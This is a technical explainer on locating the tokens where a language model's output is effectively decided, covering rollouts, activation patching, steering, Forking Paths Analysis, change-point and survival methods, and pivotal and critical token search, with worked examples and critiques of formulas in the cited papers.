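# Finding the tokens where a language model's output is decided, and testing interventions there

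## Generation, interventions and what "decided" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes all the text so far as input and computes a probability for every possible next token. A separate procedure picks one token and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Most picks affect only the wording, but at a few positions a different pick would have led to a different answer, story or action. Researchers have located such positions by restarting a response at each token and counting how many restarts reach each outcome.

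These positions matter when researchers test a model by intervening on it. They may replace a word in a partial response, overwrite some of the network's internal values, or shift those values in a chosen direction, and then check whether the output changes. They usually choose where to intervene by convention, and the outcome may already be decided by that point.

### From a prefix to the next token

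A *token* is the unit of text and can be a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. A model has a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The *prefix* at any step is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far.

The network passes the prefix through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers call an *activation*. An attention mechanism lets each position draw on the positions before it but not those after it, so the activation at the last position can carry information from the whole prefix. However, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that access to every earlier token does not guarantee a faithful summary of every fact in them.

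From the final layer's activation at the last position, the network computes one score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The constant $T$, the temperature, sets how strongly the high scores dominate. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidates for the next step of a customer-support program: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. With the same scores, halving the temperature raises the leading candidate's probability to 86.9%, and doubling the temperature lowers it to 45.3%.

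The network outputs this whole list of probabilities, and a separate step chooses the next token from it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this step to throwing a dart at a segment of length one, cut into one piece per token, with each piece as long as its token's probability. The token whose piece the dart hits comes next. Greedy decoding instead always takes the token with the longest piece. In the customer-support case, a greedy decoder would look up the order every time, while a sampling decoder at $T = 1$ would do something else in more than a third of runs.

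The software then appends the chosen token to the prefix, and every later step conditions on it. The software also stores the "keys" and "values", the vectors that attention reads, for each position it has processed, so later steps don't have to recompute them. This store is called the key-value cache, and it will matter for interventions.

Randomness enters when the next token is sampled. With the same weights and the same prefix, the network computes the same result each time, apart from small numerical differences that can depend on how a server groups requests. So two runs with identical prefixes are in identical internal states, even if they later end differently.

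### Base paths, rollouts and outcomes

To find out what else a model could have written, researchers sample new continuations from points within one of its responses. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* by Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024). The *base path* is the original response, whose positions are being analyzed. A *rollout* is a new continuation sampled from a prefix to the end of the response. The *outcome* is the feature of the finished response that the researcher wants to explain, such as its final answer or whether it refuses a request. The proportions of outcomes across many rollouts from one prefix estimate the *outcome distribution* at that prefix.

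A *forking token* is a position where exchanging one probable token for another changes the outcome distribution sharply. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a story that opens with "Billy woke up in a". The next word "hotel" may lead to a holiday story, and "spaceship" to science fiction. Forcing the word "coconut" would change the story too, but the model would almost never sample it, so they consider only alternatives probable enough to turn up in practice.

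The distribution before a choice is an average over the branches. Write $o_{t,w}$ for the outcome distribution once token $w$ stands at position $t$, and $o_t$ for the distribution just before that choice. Then

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{prefix})\, o_{t,w}$$

A balanced $o_t$ can therefore mean that every branch is itself balanced, or that two branches are nearly certain to lead to opposite outcomes. The next token largely settles the outcome only in the second case.

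Rollouts are a sound way to estimate all this because sampling one token after another from the model's unmodified probabilities gives an exact draw from its distribution over complete responses. This follows from the chain rule, as Aboulalaâ explains. If the decoder changes the probabilities first, for instance by discarding unlikely tokens, the rollouts describe the model together with that decoder. The estimates also have sampling noise. With 100 rollouts and an outcome that occurs in about 65% of them, the standard error is nearly five percentage points.

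Greedy rollouts can't show where a model's answer is decided. A greedy decoder restarted at any point on a path it generated reproduces the rest of that path. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, the answer never varies because decoding is deterministic, so its consistency is not evidence of an early decision.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

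The simplest intervention is to change the text directly. A researcher replaces one token in the base path and lets the model continue from there, which shows what follows from the new token. Resampling from a prefix keeps the text up to a chosen point, discards the rest and samples again, which shows how much the outcome depended on the tokens sampled after that point.

Other interventions change the model's activations and leave the text as it is. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting selected activations with the saved ones, and check how the scores for "Rome" and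 "Paris" change. Repeating this over layers and positions shows where the difference between the two landmarks affects the output.

The direction of copying changes what the result means. Suppose one prompt elicits the behaviour and the other does not. Copying activations from the first into the second tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the activations being replaced were necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other, since a network may have a backup route that takes over when the main one fails.

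Heimersheim and Nanda favour measuring the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, because it registers partial effects that leave the top-ranked token unchanged. They also warn that a patch that merely damages the model can increase this difference by lowering the wrong answer's score. The measure also describes only one next-token distribution, so in generated text a patch can shift it visibly without changing how a 300-token response ends.

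Some experiments patch activations during generation and then let the model continue the response. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses two runs from the same prompt, one that ends correctly and one that doesn't, and replaces one run's activation at a single layer and generation step with the other's. In any design like this, the patch has to come after the runs have drawn different tokens. Until then their activations are identical, so patching changes nothing.

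*Steering* adds a vector rather than copying one. If $h$ is the activation at some layer and position, the steered activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The remaining layers then process $h'$ as if the network had computed it. A common recipe for $v$, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) summarises, takes two groups of examples that differ in the property of interest, averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other. The same vector can then serve in many contexts, but its effect on the output depends on the activation it lands on and on what the later layers do with the sum.

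### The customary positions

Patching and steering both require choosing which token positions to change. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four choices used in the steering literature: every prompt token, only the last prompt token, every generated token, or all prompt and generated tokens. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), earlier methods either steer at one position or apply the same strength at every position they steer.

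The last prompt token is a popular place to intervene because the activation there produces the first token of the response. *Steering Awareness* (2025) steers at this position and cites earlier work suggesting that it has the most influence on meaning. An edit there can affect the rest of the response only by changing the first token or by altering cached keys and values that later positions attend to. Such an edit alters only part of the cache. In the set-up of *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), an edit before the answer can alter the keys and values stored at its own position in layers 30 to 35, but not those in layers 0 to 29 or at any earlier position. Steering at every generated token repeats the edit at each step, so it doesn't depend on the effect of an earlier edit persisting.

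Other experiments use a token count or a fixed rule to choose where to intervene. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares prompts of different lengths, so it matches patch locations by their index within the response. *VERS* (2026) steers at paragraph breaks inside a model's reasoning, and for its smallest model only from the 256th generated token onwards. This rule doesn't depend on whether an answer has already appeared. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patches at the last word of a line of verse and at the line break after it, then checks whether the next line uses a different rhyme. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) intervenes at the answer itself, overwriting the last-position activation from which the model produces a bare yes or no.

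The effect of a given steering strength also depends on which tokens are steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* increased the strength until most outputs became incoherent. For a model in Google's Gemma family, this happened at a strength of 5 when steering all prompt tokens and 50 when steering only the last one. If steering a single position has no effect, the strength may have been too low, so the result doesn't show that the position is unimportant.

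### Three senses of "decided"

None of these positions comes with a guarantee that the outcome is open there, or that it is closed. Part of the trouble is that "the model has decided" can refer to different events. Take an invented example. The prompt asks whether 91 is a prime number and requests two sentences of reasoning followed by yes or no. The base path reads:

> 91 is odd and its digits add up to 10, so neither 2 nor 3 divides it. Dividing by 7 gives exactly 13. Answer: no.

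Suppose that after "Dividing by" the model gives "7" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40%. Rollouts that continue from "7" end in "no" 95% of the time. Rollouts that continue from "5" mostly report a remainder, stop looking for divisors and end in "yes"; 20% end in "no". Before the model samples this token, the chance of "no" is therefore 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20%, or 65%.

Now add another measurement. At each prefix, compare the probability that the model assigns to the continuation "Answer: no" with the probability it assigns to "Answer: yes", and ignore every other continuation. This approximates the verdict the model would give if it had to stop there. With invented numbers throughout:

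| Prefix ends after | Rollouts ending in "no" | "No" if the verdict came at once |
|---|---|---|
| the prompt | 65% | 90% |
| "Dividing by" | 65% | 90% |
| "7" | 95% | 95% |
| "gives exactly 13." | 99% | 99% |
| "Answer: no" | 100% | already written |

In one sense, the outcome was decided at "7", because sampling the other probable token would have led to "yes" in most rollouts. In this sense, the decision happened during sampling, and the network's state just before that was compatible with both branches.

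In another sense, "no" was decided before the model generated any text. Its internal state at the last prompt token already favoured "no" by nine to one, perhaps because 91 = 7 × 13 occurs in its training data. Zhang and colleagues define commitment as the earliest position before the visible answer at which the eventual answer leads by a set margin and keeps the lead from there on. Their usual margin corresponds to about 88%, so the example qualifies from the outset, and their measurements indicate that commitment can precede the text. But the definition depends on the answer reached in a single run. If sampling had picked "5", the same early state would have preceded a "yes", and its lean towards "no" would not have counted as commitment.

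In the remaining sense, the output is decided where the answer first appears in the text, here at the word "no". Zhang and colleagues call this point the answer onset and locate it with a parser, a small program that looks for the verdict in a fixed format. A human reader would have known the answer one sentence earlier, at "exactly 13", so even the visible decision point depends somewhat on who or what is reading the text.

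A model's visible answer can be misleading evidence of its internal state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a model that is asked to choose a secret number from 1 to 10, reply only "DONE", and later reveal the number. If decoding is greedy everywhere except in the final reply, repeated runs may name different numbers. Every run is in the same state until that reply begins, so the runs cannot already have held different numbers. A printed answer can also go against the state that produced it. If the network assigns 90% to "no" and 10% to "yes" at the answer position, a sampling decoder still prints "yes" in about one run out of ten.

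The same ambiguity affects interventions. In the example, replacing "7" with "5" lowers the share of rollouts ending in "no" from 95% to 20%. A steering vector that makes "5" more likely could have a similar effect if it is applied just before that token is sampled. Applied one token later, when "7" is already in the text, the same vector might do nothing, and a researcher who tested only there could conclude that it has no influence on the answer. A vector applied just before the final word might change "no" to "yes" without changing the reasoning. The response would then contradict itself, and the result would reveal little about how the model normally arrives at an answer. Success or failure at one position may therefore not show how an intervention affects generated behaviour more generally.

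## How the likely outcome changes from token to token

Choosing a token position by more than convention requires measuring how the likely outcome changes as a response is generated. Bigelow and colleagues measured this with a procedure they call Forking Paths Analysis. It requires generating a lot of text, but it doesn't require access to the model's weights or a theory about which words should matter.

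### From one response to thousands of rollouts

The researchers first generate a single base path by greedy decoding. At each position, they take the ten most probable next tokens and keep those with a probability of at least 5%. For each token they keep, they cut the base path just before that position, append the token and sample 30 rollouts. One of these is the base path's own token at that position, so its rollouts show where the response as written usually leads. The other rollouts show where it would have led if the model had picked a different token there.

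To reduce each rollout to an outcome, Bigelow and colleagues prompted a second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to state the rollout's final answer briefly, then ran short scripts so that "1" and "1.0" would count as the same answer. They grouped answers that the scripts couldn't parse, or that weren't among the six most probable, as "Other". This process sometimes counts similar answers as different outcomes. For one question about a singer's alias, it separated "Nati Lafourcade" from "Nati Lafourcade or Natalia", so part of the change in outcome probabilities during that response is a shift between two wordings of much the same answer.

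The counts give estimates of $o_{t,w}$ for each candidate token, and then of $o_t$, the distribution just before the token is chosen. A plot of $o_t$ against $t$ shows how each answer's share changes as the response gets longer.

A base path of 150 tokens with two candidates at each position needs 9,000 rollouts. At 100 tokens each, that is 900,000 generated tokens. The actual figure was about a million tokens per base path, or roughly $2 at the prices of the time. Later search methods need far fewer rollouts because they don't examine every position equally.

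### An answer that turned on a first name

One of the clearest cases comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The question depends on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972, and the correct answer is Robin Tunney. At the first token, roughly 40% of rollouts named her, more than any other answer. The rest named Mia Sara, Mia Maestro and a few other actresses.

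These shares stayed fairly stable while the model wrote that it would first identify the actress. At position 34, the base path continued with "Mia", then "Sara", and Mia Sara's share rose to almost 100%. With "Robin" at the same position, the rollouts reached completely different outcomes. Mia Sara has the right birthday, but she was born in 1967, which is the wrong year. The response then placed her in a film she wasn't in, but this second false claim didn't change the answer, because the first had already determined it.

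Common measures of confidence don't show how the likely outcome changed during the response. When Bigelow and colleagues appended "Therefore, the answer is" to the finished greedy response, the model assigned nearly 100% probability to Mia Sara. When they sampled 300 complete responses from the prompt instead, the most common answer was Robin Tunney. Both measurements are correct for the prefix they start from, and they differ because the greedy response reached a fork and took the branch that leads away from the model's most common answer.

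A fork like this is an obvious place to try intervening. Bigelow and colleagues suggested patching activations at forking tokens to steer models more effectively. *Token-level uncertainty and hidden state dynamics in language models* (2025) connects their method with research on hidden representations.

### Detecting the jumps

A person can see the collapse at "Mia" on a plot. To compare some 200 responses, the researchers needed a rule for what counts as a jump. They first compress the distribution at each position into one number, its distance from the distribution at the start:

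$$y_t = \lVert o_t - o_0 \rVert_2$$

Bigelow and colleagues then fit a change point model to this series, which cuts it into segments and fits a straight line to each. Because the lines can slope, the model can fit a gradual drift without a cut. A program named BEAST tests many numbers and placements of cuts, then returns a probability for each number of cuts and for a cut at each position. They count a response as having a change point when at least one cut is more than nine times as probable as none.

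Compressing the outcome distribution into $y_t$ can hide a real change. Suppose three answers start at one third each, and the response first becomes nearly certain of answer A and later switches to near certainty of answer B. Both states are equally far from the start, so $y_t$ is the same before and after the switch. BEAST can also report changes that aren't real, because it rescales each series before fitting it, which magnifies tiny fluctuations in responses whose outcome hardly moves. The researchers found many of these false positives and dealt with them by tuning a noise setting by hand and adding a little random noise to every series.

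Change points also reflect only the tokens in the base path. If the model had a 10% chance of writing a word that would have reversed the answer, but didn't write it, the curve barely changes. Survival analysis accounts for these alternatives the model didn't choose. At each position, the researchers compare every alternative token with the token in the base path and add up the probabilities of those whose outcome distributions differ by more than a threshold. This sum, called the hazard, is the chance that sampling at that position would have led the response towards clearly different outcomes. Survival is the chance of getting through all the positions so far without such a departure. The main threshold is a distance of 0.6, which for a question with two possible answers means a difference of at least 42 percentage points in each answer's probability.

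### Seven tasks on GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues applied these methods to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones replaced long ago. They analysed about 30 items from each of seven tasks, which cost about $500 in total.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items with a change point | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
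| AQuA | solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | solve word problems with open answers | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

With 30 items, the standard error on the LastLetter figure is about nine percentage points, so the ranking of the middle tasks is unreliable. The difference between CoinFlip and LastLetter is large enough to trust, and the individual curves help explain it. In most CoinFlip responses, the outcome distribution stayed constant from the first token. In many LastLetter responses, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model spelled out the answer, then abruptly settled on one spelling. Many StoryCloze curves shifted gradually from one ending towards the other, without a large change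 at any single token.

Sometimes the fork is in the stated answer itself. One response to an MMLU physics question set up an equation whose solution is 8.9 m/s², the correct answer, but then gave the result as 9.8. At that point "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. Other forks were at tokens that a reader would skip over. In a GSM8k problem about weekly consumption, rollouts mostly ended in $3,528 after an opening bracket and in $504 after the word "by". The most probable outcome at the start had been 21, the correct answer.

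Bigelow and colleagues take such cases to suggest that a language model may determine its output as it goes along, whereas a person who said "hole" instead of "hotel" would correct the slip and continue the planned story. The rollouts show that the outcome was still open just before the bracket. They can't show whether the model's activations already favored one outcome, because a 60% lean and no plan at all can produce the same set of endings.

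### Two formulas that don't fit the method

The paper defines survival as

$$S(t) = 1 - \prod_{t'=1}^{t} h(t')$$

where $h(t')$ is the hazard at position $t'$. The usual definition for discrete steps is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(t')\bigr)$$

which multiplies the chances of getting past each position. The two agree for a single step and then separate. With a hazard of 0.1 at each of ten positions, the usual formula gives a survival of 0.35, while the printed one gives a number indistinguishable from 1. Survival under the printed formula can only rise as the response gets longer. The plotted curves fall, so the calculation probably used the usual product and the mistake is confined to the text. The version that Bigelow and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has the same formula.

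The other problem could affect the results. According to both versions of the paper, each rollout is weighted by the probability of its text. This counts probability twice, because more probable continuations are already sampled more often. Weighting by probability would be right for a sum over every possible continuation, but the 30 rollouts are samples, so they should count equally.

In an invented example, one continuation leads to "no" with a probability of 50%, and five differently worded continuations lead to "yes" with a probability of 10% each. The true split is even. Weighting the sampled continuations by their probability raises "no" to 83% on average, because fewer wordings lead to it. The distortion grows with the length of the text. If one 100-token rollout has a typical token probability of 0.80 and another has 0.75, the first gets more than 600 times the weight of the second,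 so one or two rollouts in a sample of 30 can determine nearly all of the estimate.

The code may not have weighted the rollouts this way. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study on other models, describes the same weighting. But its formula for the sampling error gives equal weight to all rollouts that share a next token, and the measured error behaves as that formula predicts. The description is therefore probably imprecise for the newer data. The GPT-3.5 results are still somewhat uncertain, though this affects the exact shares more than a collapse as complete as the one at "Mia".

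### How far one token can move the outcome

Some limits hold whatever the model and the task, because they follow from the rule that the distribution before a choice is the average over its branches. Let $p$ be the probability of some outcome just before a token. Let $q$ be the probability of the token that the model goes on to write, $p_w$ the probability of the outcome after that token, and $r$ the average probability of the outcome after all the other tokens. Then

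$$p = q\,p_w + (1-q)\,r$$

and rearranging gives

$$p_w - p = (1-q)(p_w - r)$$

Both $p_w$ and $r$ lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1. A token of probability $q$ can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most $1-q$. In the earlier example about whether 91 is prime, "7" had a probability of 60% and raised the share of "no" by 30 points, within its limit of 40. A token with a probability of 99% can't change the probability of any outcome by more than one point, because continuations that start with that token already had 99% of the weight in the forecast.

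An informal experiment on a newer model shows how much an unlikely token can change the outcome. *Token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, resamples a Qwen reasoning model 20 times at each token. On one anatomy question, the success rate rises from about 30% to about 80% when the model writes "anterior", a token to which it had given a probability of only 14%. A token with that probability can change the success rate by at most 86 points. The equation also implies that the other branches average a success rate of about 22%. Twenty rollouts give a standard error of up to 11 points, and the post presents hand-picked cases, but the higher rate persists over many later tokens, which noise would not produce.

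The averaging rule also limits how much an outcome can swing over a whole response. Sample a response from start to finish, and let $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_T$ be the probabilities of the outcome after each successive token. The last value is either 1 or 0, because the finished response either has the outcome or doesn't. At every step the expected next value equals the current one, so the cross terms vanish and

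$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[p_{t+1}^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_t^2\right]$$

Summed over all steps, everything on the right cancels except $\mathbb{E}[p_T^2] - p_0^2$. Since 1 and 0 are their own squares, $\mathbb{E}[p_T^2]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[p_T]$, which is $p_0$. So

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

In economics, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows this result for people's beliefs. When a person updates correctly on new information, the average movement in their beliefs matches the average drop in their uncertainty.

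For an outcome that starts at 50%, the squared changes in its probability over a response add up to 0.25 on average. A jump of 0.2 contributes 0.04, so a sampled response can contain at most about six such jumps on average. For an outcome that starts at 90%, the total is 0.09, enough for about two. These limits are the same for a chain of reasoning with 100 tokens as for one with 10,000, so most tokens in the longer chain must barely change the probability.

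Sampling noise can add to the sum of squared changes without any such limit. Near 50%, an estimate from 30 rollouts has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 13. Over 200 positions, noise alone would add about 3.3 to the sum, more than ten times what the outcome's real movement can contribute on average. A curve with many sharp reversals therefore mostly reflects sampling noise.

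This limit on total movement doesn't apply to a greedy path, because the derivation averages over tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and a greedy decoder always takes the most probable one. For example, suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.5. The top token, which has a 60% chance of being sampled, raises it to 0.7, and the only alternative lowers it to 0.2. At 0.7, the new top token also has a 60% chance and returns the outcome's probability to 0.5, while the alternative makes the outcome certain. Every step satisfies the averaging rule, yet the greedy path can alternate between 0.5 and 0.7 indefinitely. After fifty steps, the squared changes add up to 2.0, eight times the expected total for a sampled response, which would have a 40% chance of leaving this path at every step.

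Since the GPT-3.5 base paths were greedy, a large number of jumps in them proves nothing either way. The $1-q$ limit still applies, because it concerns a single choice after a given prefix, however that prefix was generated. It only requires $q$ to come from the same sampling settings as the rollouts.

### Change points on tokens that were likely anyway

Bigelow and colleagues asked whether forking tokens are just improbable words that throw the model off course. They found hardly any correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there. More probable tokens were slightly more likely to be change points, and many of the strongest change points fell on tokens the model had given a high probability.

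That can't be literally true of large jumps, because a token with a probability of 95% can contribute at most five points. Part of the conflict may come from what counts as a "high" probability. The "9" in the physics answer was the most probable token at 54%, which leaves room for a jump of 46 points. The comparison also used logarithms, which put 60% and 95% close together. In addition, the strength of a change point measures confidence that a break exists, and that confidence can be high even when the break is small, particularly after a flat series is rescaled.

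Noise probably plays a part as well. With $S$ rollouts for each candidate token, the sampling variance of an outcome's share in $o_t$ is

$$\sum_w q_w^2\,\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{S}$$

as Bigelow and colleagues set out in *Forking Fast*. If one token has nearly all the probability, only its 30 rollouts count, and near an even split the standard error is nine points. If two tokens share the probability equally, 60 rollouts contribute and the error falls to about six and a half. The estimates are thus noisiest where the model is surest of the next token, and there false jumps would tend to land on high-probability tokens.

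The fork may also be real but a few tokens earlier than the detected position. Because $o_t$ averages over the candidates at position $t$, the effect of choosing one of them first appears in $o_{t+1}$. A detector that marks the first value at the new level will therefore mark the token after the fork unless someone corrects for the shift. In the actress example, the following token is "Sara", which was presumably quite likely once the model had generated "Mia". The researchers also observed changes in the AQuA word problems that took several tokens to complete, which makes the choice of any single position somewhat arbitrary.

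More rollouts could separate these explanations, because a false jump would disappear while a misplaced one would remain, with a less certain token just before it. This matters for interventions because an edit at "Sara" comes after the choice it was meant to influence. A change point is best treated as an approximate location, and the distributions $o_{t,w}$ for the individual candidates then show which nearby token changes the likely outcome.

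The survival figures look weaker under the same kind of check. CoinFlip had no change points, and Bigelow and colleagues describe the model as certain of its answer from the start. Yet its mean survival is 0.20, which implies an 80% chance that some token would have shifted the outcome drastically. If an answer stands at 98%, the other answers share only 2% across all possible next tokens. An alternative token with a probability of 5% can then lower that answer to 60% at worst, which isn't enough to cross the threshold. Either many CoinFlip responses were much less certain than the description implies, or noise in the estimates was counted as hazard. The double weighting, if it took place, would produce this sort of noise.

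Responses with more change points did not have lower survival either. The researchers conclude that the two methods pick out different forking tokens. Some difference is expected, because survival also reflects branches that the base path never took. But a large jump at a single token requires alternatives that have substantial combined probability and lead to quite different outcomes, and these should lower survival too. The complete lack of correlation is a reason to treat the survival numbers as rough.

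### The same measurement with more rollouts

The 2024 paper's results suggest that 30 rollouts weren't enough to determine the change points in individual responses. It reports that using 10 to 20 rollouts gave a very similar number of change points to using 30, but the rank correlations were between 0.54 and 0.71. The smaller samples were also subsets of the larger one, which should have raised the correlations.

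*Forking Fast* tests this with much larger samples. Bigelow and colleagues ran two open eight-billion-parameter models, an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model, on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They sampled 200 rollouts for every candidate token, and 1,000 on two questions. They did this at every token for the chat model and at every sentence for the reasoning model. The main dataset came to 1.77 billion tokens. An AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

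Most of the jitter disappeared as the number of rollouts rose. Estimates from separate batches converged at almost exactly the rate independent sampling predicts, with the error halving for every fourfold increase in rollouts. In the pattern that remained, the outcome stayed level or drifted slowly for long stretches, with a few sharp changes between them. The 2024 paper had called the dynamics of GPT-3.5 "considerably more chaotic" than its confident answers suggest. Given the later data, much of that roughness was probably sampling error, though nobody has repeated the large-sample test on GPT-3.5 itself. The idea that some tokens matter far more than others holds up better than the impression of general instability.

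Fewer rollouts are also needed in long level stretches, because the outcome probabilities are nearly the same at neighbouring positions. *Forking Fast* first detects change points, then averages nearby counts only within the segments between them. With 30 rollouts at every fourth token, this smoothing made the estimates about as accurate as 100 rollouts without smoothing. It no longer helped when 100 rollouts were used.

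The savings are smallest at large forks, which are of most interest. In a comparison based on 21 questions, smoothing did slightly worse than the raw counts at forks that shift more than 20% of the probability. Averaging without first looking for boundaries blurred the forks, and the method's stated 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. Spacing the restarts farther apart hurt accuracy most. Near a fork, the average error rose from about 7 percentage points of misplaced probability with a restart every 4 tokens to about 16 points with one every 16. Wider spacing than that added little error, because the analysis had in effect already missed the fork.

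## Searching for the single tokens that shift the outcome

A search can use its first estimates to decide where to sample next, instead of spacing the restarts evenly. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, pivotal token search, which Microsoft used in training its 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4.

The method needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with test suites. The only two outcomes are success and failure. The success probability at a prefix is the chance that a rollout from it ends in a correct answer. A *pivotal token* raises or lowers this probability by at least a set threshold.

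### Halving the response

The search treats the whole response as one segment and estimates the success probability before and after it. If the two estimates differ by less than the threshold, the search drops the segment. Otherwise it cuts the segment in half and repeats the comparison on each half. A single token counts as pivotal if the estimates before and after it still differ by at least the threshold. Neighbouring segments share a boundary, so the program stores every estimate for reuse.

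This hypothetical example uses a stretch of 16 tokens from the middle of a longer response and a threshold of 0.2. The success probability is 0.40 until token 11 raises it to 0.80, where it stays.

| Tokens | Success before | Success after | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.40 | 0.80 | split |
| 1–8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | drop |
| 9–16 | 0.40 | 0.80 | split |
| 9–12 | 0.40 | 0.80 | split |
| 13–16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | drop |
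| 9–10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | drop |
| 11–12 | 0.40 | 0.80 | split |
| 11 | 0.40 | 0.80 | keep as pivotal |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | drop |

This search needs estimates at six prefixes (before token 1 and after tokens 8, 10, 11, 12 and 16), while a full scan needs 17. The difference grows with length, because doubling the response adds only one more cut to reach a pivotal token. For a response of 1,024 tokens with one pivotal token, the search needs 12 prefixes and the full scan needs 1,025.

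If the success probability instead rose by 0.025 at each of the 16 tokens, the search would keep splitting until every piece fell below the threshold, then return no tokens. This would be correct under the definition, even though the stretch as a whole would raise the success probability just as much.

### Shifts that cancel

Now suppose token 3 raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.75 and token 6 lowers it back to 0.40. The estimates before token 1 and after token 8 are still both 0.40, so the search drops tokens 1 to 8 and misses two shifts nearly as large as the one it found.

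The result also depends on where the cuts fall. If the downward shift came at token 9 instead of token 6, the search would find token 3 but miss tokens 9 and 11. Those two would sit in the same half and their shifts would nearly cancel, with success at 0.75 before token 9 and 0.80 after token 16.

Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that their search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the success probability nearly always moves in one direction. It doesn't in their own example, a response by OpenAI's GPT-4o to a competition mathematics problem, for which they sampled 529 continuations after each token. The success probability began at 0.31. The token "negative", which itself had a probability of 0.31, made success likely, and a later "(a)", with a probability of 0.12, put it at risk again. A segment containing both tokens would show only the net change.

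Abdin and colleagues kept only questions with an initial success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions. A finished response has a success probability of 0 or 1, so the probability changes by at least 0.2 over the whole response. With a threshold of 0.2, the first comparison therefore always leads to a split. Opposite shifts can cancel out and be missed only within the smaller segments that result.

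They also write that the search finds only pivotal tokens, which is true if the estimates are exact. But in the table's example, 20 rollouts after token 8 could give 0.65 instead of the true 0.40. An overestimate that large would occur about one time in fifty. If the other estimates are right, the estimated probability then rises by 0.25 across the left half, and the search narrows this down to token 8, which had no effect. The estimated probability rises by only 0.15 across the right half, so the search drops that half and misses token 11, the real pivotal token. With 529 rollouts an error of that size is practically impossible, but few researchers can run that many.

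### Pairs for training

Phi-4's developers could accept an incomplete search because they wanted training data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, making the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. If the GPT-4o response were the preferred text, training would reward every token in it, including the "(a)" that nearly led to a wrong answer. It would reward "(a)" especially strongly because the model had given it a low probability.

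Pivotal token search yields much narrower pairs. Each pair has a prefix that stops just before a pivotal token and two candidate next tokens, one that raises the success probability and one that lowers it. Both candidates can come from rollouts that the search has already sampled. The first round of preference training used about 250,000 examples, more than half of them from multiple-choice questions. After that round, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.5% on the MATH benchmark and from 47.3% to 53.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

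A few missed or wrongly identified tokens do little harm to a training set with many useful pairs, but they matter more to someone who wants to know where one particular response was decided. The benchmark gains support using the method to produce training data, but they don't show how often the search was right about an individual token's effect.

### Tokens after which almost nothing succeeds

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked only at wrong answers and sampled 64 rollouts after every token. They define a *critical token* as the first token after which none of the 64 rollouts reaches a correct answer and the success rate stays below 5% at every later token.

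The researchers examined 200 wrong responses by Meta's Llama-3-8B, half to school-level word problems from GSM8K and half to harder problems from MATH. All but one contained a critical token, which they present as evidence that such tokens exist. But nearly every wrong response must contain one, because once the wrong final answer is in the text, no rollout can succeed and no later tokens remain that could violate the condition on later tokens. The position of the critical token is therefore more informative than its presence.

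A score of zero also doesn't mean that the answer is impossible to reach. If the true success probability is 4%, all 64 rollouts still fail about 7% of the time. The definition doesn't account for how much the token changed, either. The token can take the score from 50% to zero, or it can be the last step of a decline that was almost complete.

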